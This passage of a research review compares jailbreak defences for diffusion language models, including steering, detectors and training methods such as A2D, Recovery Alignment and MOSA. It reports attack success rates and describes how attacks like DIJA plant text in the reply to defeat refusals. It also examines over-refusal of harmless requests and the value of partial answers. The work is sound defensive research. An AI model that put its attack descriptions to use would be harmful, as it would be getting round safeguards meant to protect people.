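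The threshold $\tau$ is 7.0 on LLaDA. If $\delta$ were 4 and the average state reached 8 along the gate direction, the gate would be (8 − 7)/4 = 0.25, and the steering would be applied at a quarter of its full strength. The gate would be closed at 6, leaving the model unsteered, and fully open at 11 or more. A harmless reply that stays below 7 at every step should therefore come out exactly as it would without steering.

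The detector is a small linear classifier. The tests used replies of 128 tokens in blocks of 32, so it runs after the first quarter of the reply. It averages the internal states over that block and converts the result into a probability of harm:

$$
p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot\bar h + b)}} .
$$

If $p$ reaches a threshold, the method replaces the whole first block and 80% of the prompt with masks. The model then refills these positions under the gated steering, so it rewrites much of the user's request as well as its answer. Unlike DiffuGuard's audit, this detector examines what the model has written, so a suspicious prompt that the model has already refused should not trigger it.

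The detector's threshold is 0.12 on LLaDA and 0.387 on Dream, so on LLaDA it fires even when its estimated probability of harm is only one in eight.

### What the rewrite achieves

The main results are averages from two judges, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. These are the ASRs on JailbreakBench:

| Model and defence | Harmful prefix | PAP | DIJA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
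| LLaDA, none | 32.7% | 6.2% | 85.5% | 41.4% |
| LLaDA, DiffuGuard | 14.1% | 9.8% | 76.5% | 33.5% |
| LLaDA, October method | 0.7% | 4.2% | 63.4% | 22.7% |
| Dream, none | 0.0% | 19.8% | 35.8% | 18.5% |
| Dream, self-reminder | 0.0% | 11.8% | 35.5% | 15.8% |
| Dream, DiffuGuard | 35.4% | 34.7% | 56.7% | 42.2% |
| Dream, October method | 0.2% | 15.8% | 36.0% | 17.3% |

On LLaDA, the average ASR fell from 41.4% to 22.7%. More than half of that drop came from the "Developer Mode" prefix, which the defence stopped almost completely. DIJA still succeeded 63.4% of the time. Results on HarmBench and StrongREJECT were similar, with averages falling by about half.

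Dream gained very little. Its average fell by 1.2 points, less than with the self-reminder, and DIJA's success rate did not fall. The two judges' ratings for Dream also differ sharply. Llama Guard 4 rated 64.3% of the undefended DIJA replies harmful, while gpt-oss rated only 7.3% harmful. With the defence, Llama Guard 4's figure fell to 60.7% and gpt-oss's rose to 11.3%.

The revision counts a reply as broken if it is empty, repeats tokens more than three times, or contains anything other than English and numbers, apart from separator lines. By this definition, at least 89% of Dream's replies to the three attacks on JailbreakBench were broken under DiffuGuard, compared with at most 5.7% under the new method and up to 7.0% with no defence. Replacing the whole answer therefore seems to avoid most of the garbled text that DiffuGuard's repair produces.

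The ablation on LLaDA shows which part stops DIJA:

| Version | ASR, JailbreakBench with DIJA |
|---|---|
| No defence | 85.5% |
| Steering, no detector | 84.0% |
| Detector and steering, prompt left intact | 82.0% |
| Detector and prompt remasking, no steering | 73.5% |
| Full method | 63.4% |

The gated steering alone has almost no effect on the attack success rate (ASR), and rewriting the first block has little effect while the prompt stays in place. The ASR falls substantially only when the method also deletes most of the request.

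Raising the share of the prompt that the method remasked from 60% to 100% cut the ASR under DIJA from 77.9% to 26.5%, according to Llama Guard 4, while refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose only from 13.2% to 17.0%. The caption names Dream as the model, but the figures fit LLaDA's results elsewhere in the paper much better. Undefended LLaDA had an ASR of 78.0% with this judge, so remasking 60% of the prompt gave essentially no protection. The model can apparently reconstruct a harmful request from the remaining 40%.

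With the whole prompt and the first block gone, the model should have almost nothing harmful left to work from. The remaining 26.5% may therefore be mostly replies that the detector missed, though Lee and Han do not report how many it missed.

They also varied when the check ran. Running it after 25% of generation gave an ASR of 59.3%, and running it at the end gave 76%, little better than no defence. This fits their earlier finding that 80% of the risky tokens in successful attacks still scored as risky 32 steps later.

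Checking after every block instead of once lowered the ASR from 59.3% to 52.6% and barely changed XSTest refusals (15.3% to 15.0%), but it raised the added computation from 19.5% to 39.4%. Lee and Han decided that the improvement did not justify the extra computation. An operator who cares more about safety than speed could reasonably decide otherwise.

### What happened to harmless answers

Most of the scores on harmless questions held up. MATH-500 and GSM8K figures are accuracy, and TruthfulQA answers had to match a reference exactly:

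| Model and defence | XSTest refusals | MATH-500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, none | 11.5% | 34.7% | 82.5% | 55.6% |
| LLaDA, DiffuGuard | 17.6% | 6.0% | 12.7% | 55.5% |
| LLaDA, October method | 13.8% | 34.5% | 73.0% | 55.3% |
| LLaDA 1.5, none | 12.0% | 35.6% | 82.5% | 56.4% |
| LLaDA 1.5, October method | 15.0% | 35.8% | 78.5% | 56.6% |
| Dream, none | 32.9% | 16.2% | 33.9% | 55.4% |
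| Dream, DiffuGuard | 31.7% | 16.6% | 33.9% | 55.5% |
| Dream, October method | 23.7% | 15.6% | 31.7% | 52.0% |

The exception is GSM8K on LLaDA, where accuracy fell from 82.5% to 73.0%. Lee and Han don't explain the drop. If it came from false alarms, and each one turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the detector must have fired on more than a tenth of the problems that LLaDA could otherwise solve. But accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on MATH-500, which also consists of maths problems. The gated steering could be the cause instead. Reporting how often the detector fired on each benchmark would show whether false alarms were responsible.

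The DiffuGuard rows are hard to reconcile with earlier tests. In May, Lee and Han found that DiffuGuard severely damaged Dream's performance on mathematics and lowered LLaDA's only slightly. In October they found the reverse, with LLaDA at 12.7% on GSM8K and Dream unharmed. Li and colleagues had measured 71.65% for LLaDA on GSM8K with the same defence. The October method's large advantage over DiffuGuard on LLaDA therefore deserves little weight. Its comparison with undefended LLaDA is more reliable because it depends on only one defence being set up correctly.

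The small rise in XSTest refusals may also understate the harm of a false alarm, because the judge is instructed to count any direct attempt as full compliance, "regardless of how accurate or relevant the answer is". Suppose someone asks, in 20 tokens, how to kill a wasp nest without hurting the cat. If the detector fires, four tokens of the question survive, and the model invents the rest. It might then explain how to feed cats, and the judge would still count that as full compliance. Dream's apparent improvement, from 32.9% refusals to 23.7%, could partly come from such answers.

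### How early can a detector look?

Checking sooner leaves less harmful text to undo, but there is also less text to check. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, tested a check that runs before the model has committed anything. With every position of the reply still masked, they added up the probabilities of refusal words and of compliance words, and took the ratio:

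$$
R_0 = \frac{\text{total probability of refusal words}}{\text{total probability of compliance words}} .
$$

A high ratio means the model is likely to refuse, which suggests a harmful request. AUROC measures detection as the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. On plainly harmful requests, the ratio scored 0.86 to 0.90 across LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream. It scored 0.37 to 0.49 on PAD and 0.15 to 0.23 on DIJA. DIJA prompts therefore usually looked safer than harmless ones, because the planted text had already pushed the refusal words out.

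To catch these attacks, Bach and colleagues added two measures of how fast the model's predictions change, one over the first quarter of generation and one over the first half. The three signals together scored 0.87 on both attacks for LLaDA, and 0.95 on PAD and 0.90 on DIJA for Dream. But the second new measure isn't available until generation is half finished, when a correction may come too late to help much.

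A trained classifier can do better at the start. ReFuse, the detector of Hazimeh and colleagues, also runs before the first token but reads internal states instead of counting words. One classifier examines the prompt and gives a probability of harm $p_P$. Another examines the masked positions of the reply and gives $p_R$. ReFuse blocks the request if

$$
\lambda\, p_P + (1-\lambda)\, p_R \ge \tau .
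$$

On LLaDA, DIJA succeeded 63.43% of the time with only the prompt classifier and 6.29% with only the reply classifier. The empty positions evidently carry information about the coming answer that the prompt's states lack. Across nine kinds of harmful request, ReFuse lowered LLaDA's average attack success rate from 63.29% to 3.31%. On Dream, the average with ReFuse was still 13.23%, mainly because ReNeLLM, an attack that hides the request inside another task, succeeded 87.22% of the time.

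When ReFuse fires, the user receives a fixed refusal. Otherwise the model answers exactly as it would without the defence, so only a false alarm can spoil the answer to a harmless request. On LLaDA, Hazimeh and colleagues found 4 refusals among 180 science questions, and none among 180 mathematics problems or 180 programming tasks. On XSTest, refusals rose from 12.22% to 15.56%. The defence adds one extra pass through the model. An attacker who could see the detector's score and reword each request up to nine times got harmful replies for 11.11% of the goals.

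A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Lee and Han report an AUROC of 0.988 for their detector on LLaDA and 0.992 on Dream, but AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks prompts, and an operator has to choose a cut-off. When Bach and colleagues fixed the false-alarm rate in advance, their detector caught fewer of the PAD and DIJA attacks on LLaDA than its AUROC suggested.

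This is worse because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. If a detector catches 95 of them and also fires on 1% of the other 9,900 requests, it blocks more harmless requests (99) than harmful ones.

### Sparing harmless requests or saving part of an answer

If a detector fires on a share $f$ of harmless requests, the average loss per harmless request is

$$
\text{loss} = f\,d_{\text{fired}} + (1-f)\,d_{\text{idle}},
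$$

where $d_{\text{fired}}$ is the damage when the defence acts and $d_{\text{idle}}$ the damage when it does not. ReFuse has $d_{\text{idle}} = 0$, and a closed gate does the same for the October method. These defences keep the total low by making $f$ small. They do nothing to reduce $d_{\text{fired}}$, which is close to the value of the entire answer.

This matters most for requests that are only partly harmful. A student might paste in five chemistry questions, one of which asks how to make a poisonous gas. A good reply would answer the four harmless questions and decline the harmful one. ReFuse would return its fixed refusal to all five. RAEC would place "sorry" near the start, and the model would probably fill in a general refusal around it. The October method would delete the first block of the reply and 80% of the text of all five questions, so the model could no longer answer the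 harmless four.

The benchmarks in these papers cannot measure that loss. Their harmful requests generally have a single harmful purpose, so the judge scores a complete refusal as a success, and their harmless requests contain nothing to remove. Bach and colleagues suggest that an operator could regenerate a flagged reply or send it to a stronger filter instead of refusing. They tested only detection, so we don't know whether a regenerated reply would keep the four good answers.

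## Can training teach a model to withhold only the harmful part?

Training has not yet taught diffusion models to decline the one harmful question among a student's five chemistry questions and answer the other four. It has protected them better than most decoding defences against attacks that plant text in the reply, with little loss of accuracy. A2D trains a model to stop writing when a reply is harmful, Recovery Alignment trains it to turn a half-written harmful reply into a safe one, and MOSA trains it to put a refusal in the middle. OpenAI has come closer to partial answers, but with models that write from left to right.

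### Ending a harmful reply

*A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual training procedure for masked diffusion models, except that in harmful replies the model is trained to predict the end token at every masked position instead of the hidden word.

Take the book review again, and treat giving away the ending as the harm:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
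| Harmful reply | The | gardener | killed | the | countess | in | chapter | nine |
| Model sees | The | mask | killed | mask | mask | in | mask | nine |
| Target | – | (end) | – | (end) | (end) | – | (end) | – |
| Safe reply | The | plot | is | slow | until | the | last | chapter |
| Model sees | The | mask | is | mask | mask | the | mask | chapter |
| Target | – | plot | – | slow | until | – | last | – |

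Jeung and colleagues describe the method as replacing harmful spans, but their algorithm labels the reply as a whole. In the harmful reply, "the" and "chapter" therefore get the same target as "gardener", and the model never learns which words made the reply harmful.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that, given the request and the visible words, the text has a probability $q$ of coming from the harmful set. Let $p_{\text{safe}}$ be the prediction that the model would learn from the safe replies alone. After perfect training, the predictions at position $i$ would be

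$$
p_i(\text{word}) = (1-q)\,p_{\text{safe},i}(\text{word}), \qquad p_i(\text{end}) = q + (1-q)\,p_{\text{safe},i}(\text{end}).
$$

Jeung and colleagues give almost the same formula but omit the small term for ordinary endings. Because the probability $q$ is the same at every masked position, the model shifts all of them equally towards the end token. With $q = 0.3$, a word that would otherwise have a probability of 0.8 drops to 0.56 and remains more likely than the end token, while a word at 0.3 drops to 0.21 and becomes less likely than it. The end token therefore becomes the most likely choice first at positions where the model's top word has the lowest probability, whether or not that word is harmful.

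A2D can still be selective about when it withholds text. If $q$ starts low and rises as the sampler fills in the reply, the words already committed stay in place.

### Safety and accuracy under A2D

According to their appendix, Jeung and colleagues trained on 1,733 harmful and 1,288 safe replies from BeaverTails. They then tested five attacks on 160 HarmBench requests, with replies of 512 tokens. The "trained to refuse" version learned to answer BeaverTails' harmful requests with written refusals. The last three columns give average accuracy on tests of general knowledge and reasoning, mathematics and science, and coding:

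| Model | Version | ASR, five attacks | ASR, DIJA | ASR, ReNeLLM | General | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Original | 60.2% | 82.9% | 56.5% | 66.6% | 41.4% | 32.6% |
| | Trained to refuse | 51.5% | 79.6% | 41.7% | 66.2% | 37.0% | 29.8% |
| | A2D | 6.8% | 1.3% | 16.7% | 66.2% | 40.6% | 35.0% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | Original | 58.4% | 82.7% | 58.3% | 66.4% | 46.9% | 32.0% |
| | A2D | 9.1% | 3.5% | 22.1% | 66.9% | 44.8% | 35.6% |
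| Dream | Original | 40.2% | 84.4% | 41.5% | 63.0% | 57.2% | 57.4% |
| | A2D | 2.8% | 0.0% | 9.4% | 62.2% | 55.9% | 57.4% |

Training on written refusals barely affected the success of DIJA attacks, while A2D almost eliminated it. A written refusal needs a run of free positions, usually at the start of the reply, but DIJA leaves only scattered gaps between fixed phrases. A2D probably worked better because it trains the model to produce an end token, which fits into any gap.

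The accuracy figures are reassuring, since a model trained to predict end tokens might also stop too soon on ordinary tasks. Mathematics scores fell by 0.8 to 2.1 points, and coding scores rose or stayed the same. Dream's coding score did not change. This is the most informative result because those tests used single blocks of 768 and 1,024 tokens, and these models are most prone to ending early in long blocks.

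The over-refusal figures are harder to interpret because Jeung and colleagues don't say how they identified a refusal. They report that models trained with A2D refused none of the safe questions in XSTest. But A2D refuses by leaving the reply blank, and a search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would count a blank reply as an answer. Other teams found that undefended Dream refused between a third and a half of these questions, so a rate of zero after extra safety training would be surprising.

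A second experiment gives a rough check. To save computation, Jeung and colleagues had LLaDA 1.5 stop immediately if, in the first step, the end token's probability at the first position exceeded 0.9. This rule rejected 1.6% of the XSTest questions. Most of those replies would probably have been blank without the rule too, so the true refusal rate may be a few per cent, which is still low.

The evaluation also included the 70 longest prompts from OR-Bench that look harmful but are safe. LLaDA complied with 39 of them before the training and 33 after, LLaDA 1.5 with 32 and then 38, and Dream with 10 and then 9. These differences are small and go in both directions, so they show no clear effect on compliance with harmless requests. Dream refused most of the prompts both before and after the training.

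### Partial, truncated or empty?

The sample replies that Jeung and colleagues print are truncated or empty. In one, the attacker told the model to begin with a sentence promising to explain how to smuggle goods. The model wrote that sentence and then only end tokens. In another, the attacker supplied steps 1, 2 and 4 of some instructions and left step 3 for the model, which filled the space with end tokens. Because LLaDA's output is cut at the first end token, a user would see only steps 1 and 2, both written by the attacker.

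For the student with five chemistry questions, the outcome could depend on their order. If the question about poisonous gas came last, the model might finish the other four answers before the end token cut off the reply. If it came second, an end token there would hide the answers to questions 3, 4 and 5, even if the model had written them. The reply might also be entirely blank, because the model reads all five questions before it commits a word. Jeung and colleagues did not test mixed requests or count blank replies.

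A separate token meaning "withheld" would avoid the cut, because the software could show it as a gap and keep the text that follows. Jeung and colleagues tried something similar by replacing the end token with one the model had never seen. DIJA's attack success rate was 3.1% with the new token, compared with 1.3% with the end token. Accuracy fell from 63.2% to 60.5% on MMLU and from 38.0% to 31.4% on the coding test MBPP. They were looking for the best refusal signal and did not try to preserve the rest of the reply.

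A new token alone would not make A2D selective, because $q$ would still be the same at every position. The training data would also have to mark which parts of each reply are harmful. Builders of safety monitors have had trouble labelling single words this way, but a reply with five separate answers should be much easier to label, since a person or a judge model could label each answer on its own.

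### Returning to a safe reply

Recovery Alignment aims to produce a written reply rather than a blank. In *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, Yamabe and Sakuma (2025) first measured how easily a few planted tokens can prevent a refusal. They took harmful replies of 128 tokens, kept some tokens at random positions, masked the rest and had LLaDA fill them in. Keeping a single token raised the ASR from 2.0% to 17.3%, and keeping 16 raised it to 88.7%. They attribute this to ordinary safety training, which always starts from a fully masked reply and so never trains the model to recover from a harmful draft.

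Their training supplies that practice:

1. It takes a reply from BeaverTails, keeps $t$ tokens and masks the others.
2. The model completes the reply.
3. A reward model, which is a separate network trained to rate replies, scores the result for safety and usefulness.
4. The training algorithm makes high-scoring completions more likely.

The number of tokens kept grows steadily. At training step $s$ of $S$,

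$$
t = \left\lfloor t_{\min} + \frac{s}{S}\,(t_{\max}-t_{\min}) \right\rfloor .
$$

The model has to learn to write something safe around the tokens that stay in the reply. If "gardener" and "countess" were kept, for example, a good recovery might be "What the gardener did to the countess is for you to find out."

These are the ASRs for LLaDA on JailbreakBench, with GPT-4o as the judge. The middle column shows a version with the same reward model and data that always started from a blank reply:

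| Attack | Original | Blank starts only | Recovery Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 harmful token planted | 17.3% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| 16 harmful tokens planted | 88.7% | 76.7% | 8.3% |
| 32 harmful tokens planted | 96.7% | 92.3% | 50.7% |
| PAD | 67.3% | 40.7% | 1.0% |
| DIJA | 92.0% | 82.3% | 35.7% |
| PAIR | 44.3% | 26.3% | 10.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 92.7% | 75.7% | 72.3% |

Training that starts from harmful drafts accounts for most of the gain against attacks that plant text in the reply, but it helps little against ReNeLLM, which plants none. With 32 planted tokens, a quarter of the reply is already harmful, and Yamabe and Sakuma consider a fully safe reply practically impossible.

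A2D did better against DIJA, with an ASR of 1.3% for LLaDA on the same benchmark. But a blank can't be harmful, whereas Recovery Alignment has to produce text that a judge will accept. The scoring was also strict, because GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5 and a 3 counted as a successful attack. A reply can get a 3 for discussing the topic without a warning, even if it isn't clearly inappropriate. With Llama Guard 3 as the judge, DIJA's success rate after Recovery Alignment was 11.7%, a third of the rate with GPT-4o. Some of the difference may come from replies that are mostly harmless but still contain the attacker's phrases.

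LLaDA's average score on eleven general benchmarks barely changed, from 52.2% to 52.6%. But its accuracy fell from 22.0% to 17.1% on the coding test HumanEval, and from 74.4% to 71.6% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. A rise on TruthfulQA, from 47.6% to 53.4%, offset much of these losses. Yamabe and Sakuma attribute that rise to the reward model, and the fall on PIQA to forgetting or a change in style.

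They also found that the training can damage replies in two ways. When they trained only on harmful examples, the model began to refuse too often, so they added the harmless examples from BeaverTails. They give no over-refusal figures for the final version, so it is unclear how well this worked. When $t_{\max}$ was too high, the model learned to produce meaningless replies that the reward model still scored highly.

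### A refusal in the middle

MOSA (Middle-tOken Safety Alignment), from Xie, Song and Luo (2026), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, trains the model to place a refusal between the 20th and 60th tokens of its reply to a harmful question. The refusal ends with an end token, so even a reply that starts by complying should soon stop. For each question, the training picks one safe and one harmful sentence, finds the place in that window where each is most probable, and rewards the model for the difference:

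$$
R = \max_k \log p(\text{safe sentence at } k) - \max_k \log p(\text{harmful sentence at } k).
$$

A penalty for moving far from the original model protects its other abilities. The whole process took about 12 minutes on two GPUs.

Across eight attacks on AdvBench, attack success rates against the undefended LLaDA were 65% to 80%. MOSA lowered them to between 4% and 14%, while the same training aimed at the first tokens lowered them only to between 22% and 36%. With MOSA, GSM8K accuracy fell from 69.8% to 68.3% and HumanEval from 32.8% to 30.4%. Xie and colleagues did not test over-refusal.

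Xie and colleagues chose the middle because planted phrases did more harm there than at the start. That seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found the start of the reply more important. But Xie and colleagues planted agreement at the start ("Sure, here is") and a procedural phrase in the middle ("The next step is"), so the wording may explain their result just as well as the position does. Wang and colleagues used the same phrases everywhere, so their test isolates the effect of position better.

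All eight attacks changed only the prompt. When Yamabe and Sakuma trained their own version of MOSA on a different dataset, DIJA still succeeded 86.7% of the time. An attacker who can insert fixed text in the middle of the reply takes up the space where the refusal should go.

Xie and colleagues describe some of the replies under attack as "quirky and incoherent". The model starts to comply, but this conflicts with its own refusal and the reply stops making sense. Decoding defences also produce broken replies like these, but with training they should be confined to requests that the model recognises as harmful.

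### What should survive?

Whether a partial answer is better than a refusal depends on how the harmful part relates to the rest. The argument for refusing is strongest when a request has a single harmful purpose. Instructions with the crucial step removed may still help an attacker, who can get the step from elsewhere. Diffusion models make this especially easy because they generate text by filling gaps. In the test with a missing step 3, a LLaDA-type model trained only on safe replies wrote the step. An attacker could take a redacted answer from a well-defended model and have an undefended one complete it.

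A harmful reply with only the harmful words removed is also of little use to an honest reader. A set of instructions might read "First, … the … until it …". A short refusal is more useful than a reply full of gaps or a blank one, because the user at least learns that the model declined to answer.

The student's five questions are a different case. The four harmless answers give no help with the gas, and the student could get them anyway by asking again without the fifth question. Refusing all five therefore prevents no more harm than refusing only the fifth, and the student loses four answers. An attacker might add harmless questions to disguise a harmful one, but the answers to those questions would still be harmless, which is a reason to judge each answer separately.

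Many requests are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. A question about how burglars defeat locks might come from a burglar or from someone choosing a lock, and a general answer would help the second person without helping the first very much. If a model can only answer in full or refuse, its response depends on a guess about who is asking. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example of how this can go wrong. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained to refuse harmful requests, gave full technical details about igniting a firework material when the request was worded neutrally, but refused a blunter request for the same details.

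### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, trained models to judge the answer instead of the asker, and used the method in GPT-5. The model first learns to consult a written safety policy and choose one of three responses: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative. Reinforcement learning then rewards each reply with the product of two scores between 0 and 1, helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$:

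$$
r = h \cdot s .
$$

Here is how the formula would rank some replies to the student, with invented scores:

| Reply | $h$ | $s$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers all five questions in full | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Declines all five, explains why and suggests a textbook | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Answers four and declines the fifth | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
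| Answers four and gives a hint on the fifth | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The formula favours a partial answer over any refusal, which neither A2D nor MOSA does. But because it multiplies the two scores, a slightly unsafe reply can score higher than a fully safe one if it is helpful enough, as the last row shows. The result therefore depends on how much the safety score penalises small violations.

To isolate the effect of the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in safety training. Outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged both models' replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of replies safe from the model trained with the new method, against 87% from the model trained to refuse. They rated the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. The new model also gave a third fewer replies that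 they judged clearly unsafe.

Automatic grading of about 9,000 prompts gave similar results, except that the new model was slightly less safe than the refusing one on plainly malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mild. Under OpenAI's existing policy, the model should refuse even information that is otherwise allowed if the user states an intention to cause harm.

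On malicious prompts, the average helpfulness score rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1 and a reply with safety advice scores 2, so much of the rise could come from politer and more informative refusals. The rise therefore does not show that the model answered part of the request. The study also sorted prompts into harmless, ambiguous and malicious, without a separate category for requests that combine harmless and harmful questions.

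### Bringing partial answers to diffusion models

Recovery Alignment would be well suited to trying this reward because its reward model already scores both safety and usefulness. A researcher could replace that model with one that gives credit for every harmless question answered, then start training from drafts in which one answer is harmful and the others are sound. A test would also need several questions per request, with a separate score for each answer and the harmful question in a different place each time. None of the papers on A2D, Recovery Alignment and MOSA includes such a test.

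Defences that don't change the model's weights face a related problem, because most of them use refusals as their examples of safe text. Lee and Han's first safety direction came from 20 paraphrased refusals, and Refusal-Aware Early Commitment looks for words such as "sorry". A method that steers a reply towards those examples will tend to produce a refusal, however precisely it chooses where to intervene.

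In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) changed the examples for two left-to-right models, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5. They collected one set of bare refusals and another of refusals that explain the danger and suggest a safe alternative, then took the difference between the model's average internal states on the two sets. They removed the part of this difference that points towards refusal in general, which left a direction from a curt refusal to a constructive one.

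During generation, the method fades the push towards refusal and strengthens the push towards alternatives. At token $i$ of at most $T$, the two strengths are

$$
\lambda_{\text{ref}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{ref}}^{(0)}\left(1-\sqrt{i/T}\right), \qquad \lambda_{\text{alt}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{alt}}^{(0)}\left(1+\sqrt{i/T}\right).
$$

A quarter of the way through, the first has halved and the second has grown by half. Kwon and colleagues found that this produced more constructive replies to harmful requests and preserved performance on harmless ones. The gain was largest for models that otherwise gave short refusals. The replies still decline the whole request, so the student would get a better explanation but not the four answers.

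The schedule also relies on the model writing from left to right, but a diffusion model can fill a position near the end of the reply in an early denoising step. An adaptation would have to set the two strengths by position instead of by step, so that from the first step the opening leaned towards refusal and the rest towards alternatives.
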